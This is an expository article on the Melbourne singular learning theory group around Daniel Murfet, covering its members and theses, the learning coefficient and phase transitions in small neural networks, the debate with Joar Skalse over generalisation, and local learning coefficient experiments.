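# Daniel Murfet's students and the Melbourne singular learning theory group

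## Who was in the Melbourne group, and the mathematics they worked on

The Melbourne singular learning theory group was a loose circle of mathematicians, statisticians and students at the University of Melbourne who, from about 2020, tried to explain the behaviour of neural networks with singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded SLT and spent some twenty years developing it with his students and collaborators. It deals with statistical models, such as neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Daniel Murfet, a pure mathematician, was at the centre of the group. Several members later moved into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and took the group's methods with them.

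The University of Melbourne's *Dr Daniel Murfet* page lists Murfet's interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he described himself as an algebraic geometer by training who later spent some years on linear logic (a logic that keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption). He began following deep learning in the early 2010s because of friends and colleagues at UCLA, where he was a postdoc. Two things persuaded him that there might be real science in it: AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper by Hestness and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls predictably as its training data grows. When he first opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*,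 he decided that geometry couldn't possibly be that useful for statistics and put it away, but he eventually came back to it.

The first results appeared in October 2020. Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists two preprints from that month, one on program synthesis with James Clift and James Wallbridge, and one from "MDLG", the Melbourne Deep Learning Group. The MDLG preprint, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020), argued that much of the standard statistical toolkit assumes models are not singular and so does not apply to neural networks, and that SLT is the right replacement. Its six authors, all in Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics, were Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei, Mingming Gong, Hui Li, Jesse Gell-Redman and Thomas Quella. Wei is first author of the journal version (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2023).

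Some of the teaching took place on Metauni, a network of virtual spaces on the game platform Roblox and the chat service Discord. Murfet spoke there on the theory of deep learning in January 2021 and later ran a weekly seminar on Watanabe's theory. Metauni (2025) still listed the seminar in May 2025, under the motto "Singularities are knowledge". The audience was small at first. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the number of people interested in SLT had grown about tenfold since the group began.

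### The people and their ties to Murfet

Susan Wei was Murfet's colleague and co-author, not a student. Wei was a lecturer at Melbourne from 2018 to 2024 and then became an associate professor at Monash University, also in the city, according to Wei's curriculum vitae. The CV also lists Edmund Lau, who began a Melbourne doctorate in 2020 with Wei and Murfet as joint supervisors, and Hui Li, from the 2020 paper, who was Wei's doctoral student.

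Liam Carroll finished his master's thesis, *Phase transitions in neural networks*, in October 2021. Murfet supervised it, as the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* page confirms, and Quella was second supervisor. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts finished his, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, in October 2022. Murfet lists it with his other master's students' theses, although Farrugia-Roberts gave his affiliation as the School of Computing and Information Systems in a later paper, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. Two lesser-known SLT theses date from the same years. Spencer Wong wrote on the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks, and Tom Waring, now a doctoral student in Rome, applied Watanabe's theory to program synthesis using Turing machines. Murfet also continued to supervise pure mathematics theses, including Jackson Godfrey's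 *Superbicategories* in October 2021.

The AI safety non-profit Timaeus named five Melbourne doctoral students among its collaborators when it announced itself in October 2023: Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Will Troiani and Rohan Hitchcock. Their ties to Murfet differ a good deal.

Troiani's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Murfet as supervisor of a master's degree (2017–2019) and as joint supervisor, with Thomas Seiller in Paris, of a doctorate (2020–2024). Both theses concern logic and geometry, and Troiani's work on SLT came afterwards. Chen wrote a 2023 paper with Lau, Wei, Murfet and the independent researcher Jake Mendel. Timaeus described Chen in early 2024 as a Melbourne PhD student but named no supervisor. Chen is not on Wei's list of doctoral students, so Murfet seems the most likely supervisor. Gerraty's supervisor is harder to guess. Gerraty describes a Melbourne doctorate that uses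 methods from quantum field theory to study the singularities of a network's loss, and lists two talks at the 2023 summit on SLT and alignment, but does not mention a supervisor.

Hitchcock's master's thesis, *Differentiation, Division and the Bicategory of Landau-Ginzburg Models*, which Murfet lists for October 2022, is about geometry rather than learning. A page from the University of Melbourne's electrical engineering department lists a doctoral thesis by Rohan Hitchcock on machine learning for particle-based models, supervised by Jonathan Manton. This is probably the same Hitchcock who was Murfet's master's student, since the name and university match and Timaeus had a Melbourne doctoral student of that name among its collaborators, but neither record mentions the other degree.

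Timaeus hired George Wang as a research assistant in October 2023, when Zach Furman was still an independent researcher. By February 2024 Timaeus described both as its research assistants and referred separately to "Daniel Murfet's group". Wang's recorded link to Murfet is as a co-author. Furman later had a Melbourne affiliation. The notice for Furman's May 2025 seminar, *Introduction to singular learning theory*, lists "University of Melbourne / Timaeus", and Furman's profile at the Future of Life Institute lists only the university. Neither names a degree or a supervisor. By Murfet's own account, he had already left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, so the affiliation is weak evidence that Furman was ever formally his student.

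### Why neural networks are singular

Murfet credits nearly all of the theory that follows to Watanabe. The theory starts by distinguishing two kinds of statistical model. A model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and even an infinitesimal change in the parameters changes the distribution (technically, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Bayesian learning uses the data to assign probabilities to the parameters, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. In a regular model, learning is simple. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the true parameter and takes the shape of a Gaussian bell curve.

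A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. In a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into one unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes. The same holds for any other positive scaling factor, so there is a continuous path of parameters along which the network's output stays the same.

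This kind of freedom is called degeneracy. Murfet regards the scaling example as the boring kind, because it is present nearly everywhere and could in principle be divided out. The interesting kind varies from one parameter to another. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes b·tanh(ax), and the right answer is zero for every input. Then every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, and these parameters form a cross in the plane. From most points on the cross, one can move along only one line and stay on it. From the centre, one can move along either of two lines, but not both at once. The centre is a singularity in the geometer's sense, and it is why a statistical theory of such models needs algebraic geometry.

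### What the learning coefficient measures

SLT describes this geometry with a number called the learning coefficient, λ, which the group's theses call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Lower values mean more degeneracy. The relevant loss is the population loss, which is the average over all possible data rather than one finite dataset.

Murfet's example has ten parameters. Near one minimum, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀². Any movement away from this minimum raises the loss, and λ is half the number of squares, which is 5. Near another minimum, the loss looks like a sum of eight squares. Changing the other two parameters doesn't affect the loss, so the minimum is a plane instead of a point, and λ = 4.

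The half appears because λ measures how quickly the volume of parameter space within a small tolerance t of the minimum loss shrinks as t decreases. For a sum of d′ squares, this volume is proportional to t^(d′/2), and in general it shrinks roughly like t^λ. If the tolerance becomes a hundred times stricter, the volume falls by a factor of ten billion when λ = 5 and by a factor of a hundred million when λ = 4. A more degenerate solution has a smaller λ, so its volume relative to that of a less degenerate one grows as the tolerance tightens.

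λ does not depend on the steepness of the squares. Replacing x₁² with 50x₁² multiplies the volume by a constant but does not change the exponent. Murfet and colleagues used this to challenge the deep learning folklore that "flat" minima, with flatness measured by curvature, generalise better. They argued that in a singular model, the number of directions in which the loss rises matters more than how sharply it rises.

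The loss of a real network does not usually reduce to a sum of squares, so λ needs a more general definition. Let K(w) be the gap between the model with parameter w and the truth (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let φ(w) be the prior, the probability assigned to each parameter before any data. The integral of K(w)^z φ(w) over all parameters is a function of the complex number z, and its largest pole, the largest z at which it blows up, is −λ. For a single square this gives λ = 1/2, as it should. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom than any square, it gives 1/4, so one parameter counts as half an effective parameter. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if some parameter matches the truth exactly, and it depends on the truth as well as on the model. Murfet and colleagues checked this dependence in a simple family of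 networks and found that λ was lower when the true function was simpler.

In Bayesian learning, λ also governs how well a model generalises to new data. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior, and after n samples its expected error is about λ/n above the minimum. For a single best-fitting parameter, the excess error is C/n, where the constant C equals λ in regular models and is generally larger in singular ones. To test whether partial averaging also helps, Murfet and colleagues took small ReLU networks with three inputs, fixed the early layers at their trained values, and sampled from the posterior over the 18 parameters in the last two layers. This partial averaging improved on the single best setting. The Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the best setting as if the model were regular, had errors at least ten times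 those of the other approximations. These are toy networks, and the result is best read as an illustration of the theorem.

### Free energy and the crossover

Bayesians compare models by the probability each one gave to the observed data, averaged over the prior. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Statistics courses teach an approximation to it, the Bayesian information criterion: n times the loss, plus (d/2) log n, where log is the natural logarithm. For a network with a million parameters and a million samples the second term comes to about 6.9 million, a penalty so large that one would almost never choose a neural network. Murfet and colleagues pointed out that the derivation assumes a regular model. Watanabe's formula holds for singular models too:

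F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss per sample. λ can be far below d/2, so large networks may be much simpler by this measure than their parameter count suggests.

The formula also applies to each region of parameter space, with that region's own loss and λ. The posterior gives each region a weight proportional to e^(−F). A region can have the most weight by being accurate or by being degenerate. Accuracy matters more as n grows, because nL grows much faster than log n.

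Take the two minima from Murfet's example, and suppose that the ten-square solution has a loss lower by 0.01. Its λ is higher by 1. Its advantage in free energy is therefore 0.01n − log n. With 300 samples this is negative, and the posterior favours the simpler solution by about 15 to 1. The two draw level when 0.01n = log n, at about n = 647. With 1,000 samples the more complex solution is ahead by 22 to 1, and with 1,500 by more than 2,000 to 1. The posterior has moved from one kind of solution to another, and this is what SLT means by a phase transition. (If the gap in loss were 0.001, the switch would wait until about n = 9,100.)

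This arithmetic is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior. If that constant favoured the simpler solution by 1, the crossover would move from 647 to about 764. Murfet told Filan that in the group's toy experiments the constant was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes used. The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data, and Watanabe concedes in a 2024 review, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

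### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A larger gap, which affects nearly everything the group went on to do, is that the theory describes Bayesian learning as data accumulate, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. This method keeps a single setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. A posterior can shift probability between distant regions of weight space, but gradient descent has to travel from one to the other and may never arrive. Murfet said that expecting stages in training because there are phase transitions in the posterior is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". Carroll opened his online exposition, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, with a similar warning that Watanabe had proved the core theorems but their bearing on modern deep learning was "still speculative".

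In the comments on Timaeus's launch announcement, one reader doubted that the sudden drops in the loss curves of real networks had anything to do with phase transitions in the physicist's sense. The research team replied by distinguishing two kinds of phase transition. A Bayesian phase transition, the kind worked out above, occurs at a critical number of samples. A dynamical phase transition occurs during training, when the weights are influenced for a while by one critical point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero) and then by another. The team acknowledged that the link between the two is "not obvious".

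It did propose a test. Suppose training moves from solution A to a solution B with lower loss. If B also has the higher λ, the free energy formula guarantees a crossover at some large enough n, so a Bayesian transition underlies the dynamical one. If B's λ is the same or lower, B has the lower free energy at every n, so there is no crossover. Estimating λ at both solutions therefore gives evidence either way, though I think the evidence is fairly modest.

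 It shows that the posterior would make the same move, and leaves open whether gradient descent makes it for the same reason.

The best case for a closer connection comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. When their weights start small, training tends to find a crude low-rank approximation first and then add one rank at a time. Murfet described this as the same progression from simple to complex that SLT predicts for the posterior. He also called it a big leap to assume that ordinary networks behave this way, and did not expect a general proof soon. His practical answer was that λ, measured around a particular trained network, has its own meaning because it describes how the loss responds when one perturbs the weights. Researchers can measure λ during training and compare it with what the network has learned, without first proving that gradient descent is Bayesian.

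## The master's theses: degeneracy and phase transitions in small networks

Carroll's thesis, *Phase transitions in neural networks*, studied the Bayesian posterior rather than gradient descent. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll says it demonstrates that the posterior of a small ReLU network goes through phase transitions when the function that generates the data (the true function) changes. The networks were small enough that Carroll could work out every parameter that reproduces the true function exactly, and so knew where to look for the phases.

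### Phases and the two orders of transition

The vocabulary comes from physics. Water can be liquid or gas, and at each temperature it takes the phase with the lower free energy. In Carroll's version, a phase is a neighbourhood of one singularity of the loss. Carroll allowed that any region of parameter space can be called a phase, but the word is useful only when the regions differ in geometry, so that one is more accurate and another more degenerate.

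In a first-order transition, the phase with the lowest free energy changes, as in the crossover between Murfet's two minima. Carroll's simplest example has a single parameter w. The minimum at w = −1 is exact and has λ = 1/2, while the one near w = 1 is slightly inaccurate and has λ = 1/4. The posterior moves from the minimum near w = 1 to the one at w = −1 at about 17 samples.

In a second-order transition, two phases merge, or one appears or disappears. Carroll's example is the loss (w + 1 − θ)²(w − 1 + θ)⁴. As θ rises to 1, the two minima merge, the loss becomes w⁶, and λ falls to 1/6, which is lower than its value at either minimum before the merger. A phase can also disappear without ever having held much of the posterior, in which case the transition has little effect on the model's predictions.

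### Two nodes that become one

Carroll's networks take two inputs and have one hidden layer. Each hidden node's output is zero on one side of a line in the plane and rises steadily on the other. Carroll listed the ways two such networks can compute the same function over the whole plane, and proved the list complete. One can rescale a node's weights, relabel the nodes, or, in special cases, reverse the direction of some of them. If the model has more nodes than are needed to compute the true function, each spare node either contributes only a constant or shares its line with another node.

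In the first experiment the truth has two nodes with weight vectors (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ), biases of −1/3 and outgoing weights of 1. The vectors point in opposite directions at θ = 0, rotate towards each other as θ grows, and coincide at θ = π/2. The truth is then 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), which one node can compute alone. The model also has two nodes, so at π/2 it can match the truth with both nodes active or with only one.

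Carroll sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution by simulating a particle rolling over a landscape. Carroll ran four trials of 20,000 samples for each value of θ, using a standard normal prior and inputs drawn uniformly from a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. To cancel the scaling freedom, Carroll multiplied each weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight. An even split then appears as two vectors of length about 1, and a one-node solution as one vector of length about 2 and another of length near 0. Estimating λ by sampling was very hard at the time, so the findings are based on where the samples landed.

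At θ = π/2 the posterior favoured the one-node solution, and hardly any samples lay near the even split. The switch had already happened at about θ = 1.26, where the two true vectors are still about 36 degrees apart and no one-node network computes the true function. The one-node solution is slightly wrong there, but it has more of the posterior because it is simpler.

Counting parameters shows why. Each node has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and the output has its own bias, so a two-node network has nine parameters and a one-node network has five. If λ is half the parameter count, the gap in λ is 2. By the free energy formula, the one-node solution then has the lower free energy until its extra loss per sample exceeds 2 log n / n, which would be about 0.014 for 1,000 samples. The switch at 1.26 therefore depends on the sample size, and should move closer to π/2 with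 more data.

The count is a stand-in for λ, though. Watanabe's main theorems assume an analytic loss, one that equals its power series near every point, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, so it isn't analytic there. Carroll relied on a later theorem by Watanabe, which bounds the free energy of ReLU networks from above using the parameter count of the smallest network that computes the true function. This bound makes the direction of the result unsurprising, but it isn't enough to predict the critical angle.

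There are other reasons for caution. Carroll thought the prior, which is centred on zero, had some effect on the preference for an idle node. The preference survived under wider priors, but the sampler became unstable, so that check is incomplete. The two regions also leave out many exact solutions. At π/2 the nodes can divide the total length of 2 in any proportion and still be exactly right, but a division such as 0.5 and 1.5 belongs to neither region. Finally, Carroll's list of symmetries assumes inputs from the whole plane, whereas the experiment drew them from a square. A node whose line misses the square can be inactive on all the data whatever its weights are.

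### Three nodes that cancel

The second experiment tests the reversal symmetry, which is easiest to see with one input. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x + 1) are the same function. Between −1 and 1, both nodes are off in the first network and on in the second, so the outputs match only because the slopes sum to zero.

Carroll's version in the plane has three nodes with weight vectors 120 degrees apart. The vectors can all point away from a central triangle or all point into it, where their slopes cancel. Carroll called the inward arrangement the weight-annihilation phase, but later agreed that "weight-cancellation" would have been a better name. In the experiment, Carroll stretches one of the true vectors by a factor ϑ between 1 and 3. Both arrangements are exact at ϑ = 1, but only the outward one is exact for larger ϑ.

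The posterior favoured the outward arrangement throughout, even at ϑ = 1, so there was no first-order transition. Samples from the inward arrangement disappeared at about ϑ = 2, which Carroll counts as a second-order transition in which a phase is destroyed. It is less clear why the posterior favoured the outward arrangement when both are exact. Carroll's calculation on a simpler case pointed to errors from imperfect cancellation in the central region. It also suggested that the two arrangements might have the same λ and differ only in smaller terms of the free energy, though Carroll labelled this explanation speculative. If it is right, λ explains the first experiment's result but not this one.

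In both experiments, Carroll varied the true distribution and sampled a new posterior each time. He did not follow a network through training, so the transitions are not direct evidence about gradient descent.

### The dispute over generalisation

In June 2023 Carroll turned the thesis into an online series, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and Murfet as "editor-in-chief". The opening post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, argued that SLT offers a lot of insight into why neural networks generalise well in the Bayesian setting, and that these insights might well carry over to modern deep learning. A later post was titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. One early reader complained that the series made a straw man of classical theory, since VC theory, for example, already measures a model by the range of behaviours it can produce, not by its parameter count.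 The reader agreed, though, that VC theory also fails to explain neural networks.

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on generalisation himself, published a fuller criticism in November 2023, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse noted that a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should generalise very badly, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits generalises well. Such a network can often fit random labels too, so it can represent many bad solutions, and the puzzle is why training finds a good one. Skalse argued that SLT can't explain this, because the theory doesn't guarantee that a solution with a low λ is a simple function.

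Skalse's example was a polynomial of degree four whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters. He argued that the complicated solution x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary around it. In fact, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the family, because each coefficient adds 1/2 whether its target is zero or not. But he was right that a more complicated function can have a lower λ, as a model with a single parameter s shows. Let f(x) = (1 + s³)x². At s = 0 this is x², the squared error grows like s⁶, and λ = 1/6. At s = −1 it is the zero function, the squared error grows like (s + 1)², and λ = 1/2. The more complicated function has the lower λ only because of how s enters the formula.

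Murfet was unsure which solution in the polynomial example had the lower λ, but he agreed that some model of this kind must exist. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he distinguished two questions that people call the generalisation puzzle. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He said SLT reduced the second question to why λ and a related quantity, the singular fluctuation, are low for neural networks on such data, but that he didn't know much about the answer. He also called it fair criticism that the informal writing on SLT had let readers believe the harder problem was solved.

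Carroll was less apologetic, saying that an attention-grabbing title seemed warranted because almost nobody had heard of SLT when the series came out. The body of the post said only that singular models have the "capacity" to generalise. Carroll also called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice, citing the one-node solution from the thesis. Skalse agreed that λ and simplicity are almost certainly correlated in neural networks, but objected that the theorems don't establish this correlation, so it has to be assumed separately.

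Carroll's experiment supports the correlation, but in a favourable case, since the true function was itself a tiny network. Another commenter argued more generally that if a network of width three generates the data, a model of width four has a spare unit and therefore a lower λ than it would have on data from a wider network. Skalse replied that this relies on the assumption that small networks describe the world well.

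Skalse overstated his case when he wrote that SLT "abstracts away" from the prior and from the map that takes parameters to functions. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré pointed out that λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution, and that it gives the expected error of Bayesian prediction. A narrower objection remains, which is that the general theorems hold for any λ, and someone still has to work out its value for real networks and real data.

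Skalse preferred a different explanation, in which simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a post that grew out of a comment on Carroll's series, proposed a similar counting argument for networks with discrete weights and asked what the full theory adds to it. One answer is that λ describes how the count changes as the allowed error shrinks, which a single count at a fixed error does not capture.

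A separate worry is the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data. Skalse thought that classical theory already explains generalisation in that limit. Murfet regarded the limit's usefulness as an empirical question, and said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at modest sample sizes in a toy model. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that for large networks and finite data the approximation error could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. Success in a toy model is weak evidence against such errors in large networks.

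Murfet and Skalse disagreed least about phase transitions. Murfet said the value of SLT lay there for now, and Skalse thought it might give a good account of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Researchers outside Melbourne have since taken up the subject. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also uses toy models.

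### Farrugia-Roberts on redundant units

Phuong and Lampert had earlier shown that almost all ReLU networks of a broad class have only the scaling and relabelling freedoms, so a network with randomly chosen weights has no idle or duplicate nodes. This was awkward for Carroll's account of idle nodes, but Carroll answered that a network may still lie extremely close to one that has them. Farrugia-Roberts's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, and the papers that grew from it study the rare networks with idle or duplicate nodes, and the networks near them, using tanh in place of ReLU.

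The network has one input and h hidden units. It computes d + a₁tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕtanh(bₕx + cₕ), and a unit can be redundant in four ways:

- Its outgoing weight a is zero, so it contributes nothing.
- Its incoming weight b is zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias d can absorb.
- It has the same b and c as another unit. One can merge the two and add their outgoing weights.
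- Its b and c are exactly the negatives of another unit's. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can merge the two and subtract one outgoing weight from the other.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only cases. If none of them applies, no smaller network of this type computes the same function.

Two units that both compute tanh(2x + 1), with outgoing weights a₁ and a₂, together contribute (a₁ + a₂)tanh(2x + 1), so the function depends only on the sum of the weights. If the sum is 3, the pairs (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−7, 10) all give the same function, and the equivalent parameters form a line. At (3, 0) the second unit contributes nothing, so its incoming weight b and bias c can also take any values without changing the function.

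This makes it possible to transfer one unit's role to another without changing the function at any step. If the first unit computes the whole function and the second has zero outgoing weight, one can set the second unit's b and c to match the first's, shift the outgoing weight across, and then change the first unit's b and c freely. In a network without redundancy, the only equivalent parameters come from swapping units and flipping their signs, which gives eight isolated points for two units.

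Farrugia-Roberts turned these moves into an algorithm that removes redundancy, gives every remaining unit a positive incoming weight, and sorts the units. Two parameters compute the same function exactly when the algorithm reduces them to the same result. Running it in reverse gives the full set of parameters equivalent to a given one. If there is any redundancy, this set is connected, and a path of straight segments within it joins any two of its points. Seven segments are always enough if half the units or fewer could compute the same function. Most of this was already in the thesis, but the paper does not list the seven-segment bound among the thesis results.

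These paths matter for SLT because equivalent parameters have equal loss. The loss is therefore constant along each path, so a minimum with redundant units is always degenerate. Farrugia-Roberts did not compute λ for such minima, which would also require knowing how fast the loss rises away from the paths and whether several of them cross at the minimum.

### How hard it is to find a nearby smaller network

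In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) studied networks that are close to redundant ones. The rank of a parameter is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute its function exactly. An algorithm finds it quickly, in time proportional to h log h for a network with h hidden units. The proximate rank, which is the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight by at most a small amount ε, is much harder to find.

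Suppose three units have the same bias and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, with outgoing weights well above zero, and let ε = 0.1. Moving the outer two incoming weights to 1.08 makes all three the same, so one unit is enough. But a greedy method that starts a group at 1.00 will include 1.08, exclude 1.16 because it is too far from 1.00, and return two units. Farrugia-Roberts gives a greedy algorithm like this, which is fast and always returns an upper bound, though not always the tightest one.

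No fast method can always find the best way to merge units unless P = NP. Each unit can be plotted as a point with coordinates b and c, and merging units then amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. Farrugia-Roberts showed that any logical formula can be encoded as a layout of points that has a sufficiently small cover only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether the proximate rank is below a given number is therefore NP-complete.

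This is a worst-case result, and the hard cases are contrived networks that lie exactly between several smaller ones. Farrugia-Roberts notes that k-means clustering is also NP-complete, yet people routinely solve it well enough. Whether ordinary training ends up near compressible parameters is a more important question, and the answer is unknown. In 2021, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that very similar operations can remove many weak or correlated units from trained networks without much loss of performance. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since two networks can compute similar functions with quite different weights. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Farrugia-Roberts also characterised the set of all parameters up to a given rank. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*, a 2024 workshop paper by Farrugia-Roberts, describes this set as a union of linear subspaces.

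### Wong, Waring and Hitchcock

The other master's theses that The Rising Sea lists from these years received much less attention. One is Spencer Wong's *From Analytic to Algebraic: The Algebraic Geometry of Two Layer Neural Networks* (May 2022). The title points to a practical difficulty in SLT. The algebraic tools for calculating λ by hand work best on polynomials, and tanh is analytic but not a polynomial.

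Tom Waring's *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics* (October 2021) is about the search for a program that reproduces given examples of inputs and outputs. It builds on the 2020 preprint by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, which places Turing machine programs in a continuous space so that Watanabe's theory applies to them. Different programs can produce the same outputs, much as different weights can in a neural network.

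Rohan Hitchcock's *Differentiation, Division and the Bicategory of Landau-Ginzburg Models* is pure mathematics. Landau-Ginzburg models come from physics, and mathematicians study them through the singularities of polynomials, a long-standing interest of Murfet's. Hitchcock also had a small part in the neural network work at the time, as one of three people Farrugia-Roberts thanked for comments on the compressibility paper.

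## Experiments on measuring degeneracy, from toy networks to language models

Carroll had no practical way to estimate λ in 2021. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of λ for a single trained network and explains how to estimate it in practice. Almost all of the group's later experiments depend on this method. The first version, from August 2023, had only Edmund Lau, Wei and Murfet as authors. Zach Furman and George Wang joined for the later version, which was published in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

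### Estimating λ around a trained network

The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies Watanabe's volume-scaling definition to a small ball around one parameter w*, such as the weights at the end of training. To estimate it, one starts a random walk at w*, lets it wander nearby, and records how far the loss rises:

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of training examples, and the walk visits each parameter w with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), where L is the training loss. The volume of parameter space with excess loss below t grows like t^λ, so there are more parameters at higher loss, but the chance of visiting each one falls like e^(−nβt). Together these give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. This ignores a logarithmic correction that some singularities need. With a million examples, nβ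 is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.0001 in the loss means an LLC of about 7.

The value β = 1/log n comes from an earlier result by Watanabe. The ordinary posterior has β = 1, so this smaller value penalizes high loss far less during the walk. With this value, the average of nL along the walk matches the two leading terms of the free energy, nL + λ log n.

To keep the walk near w*, Lau and colleagues added a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from w*, which acts like a spring. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), combines three things in each step: a small move down the slope of the loss on one batch of examples, a pull from the spring, and some random noise. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. If the spring is too weak, the walk can slide into a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may even turn negative. If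 it is too strong, the samples mostly reflect the spring. The step size matters most. If it is too small, the walk ends before it has explored enough and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, the numbers can diverge.

Checking the estimator requires networks whose learning coefficient, λ, is known. The most realistic ones available are deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula. Lau and colleagues ran 545 experiments on randomly generated deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. In every class, the estimates closely tracked Aoyagi's values, both at a perfect solution that the experimenters had constructed and at one that gradient descent had found.

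The check is slightly inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's perfect solutions, while the experiment measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one, where it could be higher. Lau and colleagues did not expect a large difference but could not rule one out. They also tuned the sampler separately for each size class. Their advice on tuning comes largely from these networks, so it is a weak guide to the right settings for a network whose λ is unknown.

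For ordinary networks they therefore relied on comparisons. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on a set of small photographs, varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of the runs, because it fell to zero in them. Separately, a network with 1.9 million parameters that classified handwritten digits had an LLC of around 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have a λ of about 930,000. The exact LLC figure deserves little weight, but moderate errors in the estimate would not account for so large a gap.

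In an appendix to the paper, Lau and colleagues concede Skalse's point that a low λ does not guarantee a simple function. They suspect that the LLC might track a more general kind of simplicity in real neural networks, but leave that to future work.

### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The estimator let researchers compare phase transitions in the posterior with sudden changes in training. Chen, Lau and colleagues did this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced the year before. The network has to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them, and only one of the six is non-zero at a time. It has six biases and 12 weights, and the weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each input.

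Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In a 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions and the sixth has length zero, so the network doesn't represent the sixth input. They also worked out the exact LLC of several of these solutions:

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5-gon with a positive bias on the unused input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
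| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Counting parameters gives the LLCs of the 6-gon and the 5-gon. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 parameters to fix in the 6-gon, so its LLC is half of 17, or 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two weights and its bias are also free to vary, which leaves 14 parameters to fix and gives an LLC of 7.

The 5-gon is simpler but less accurate than the 6-gon, so the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as data accumulate. The free energy formula predicts the switch at a sample size of about 600. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size, sorted the posterior samples by number of corners, and found the switch between 600 and 700, which is good agreement for such small sample sizes. Below a sample size of about 400, the sorting became too uncertain for a useful comparison.

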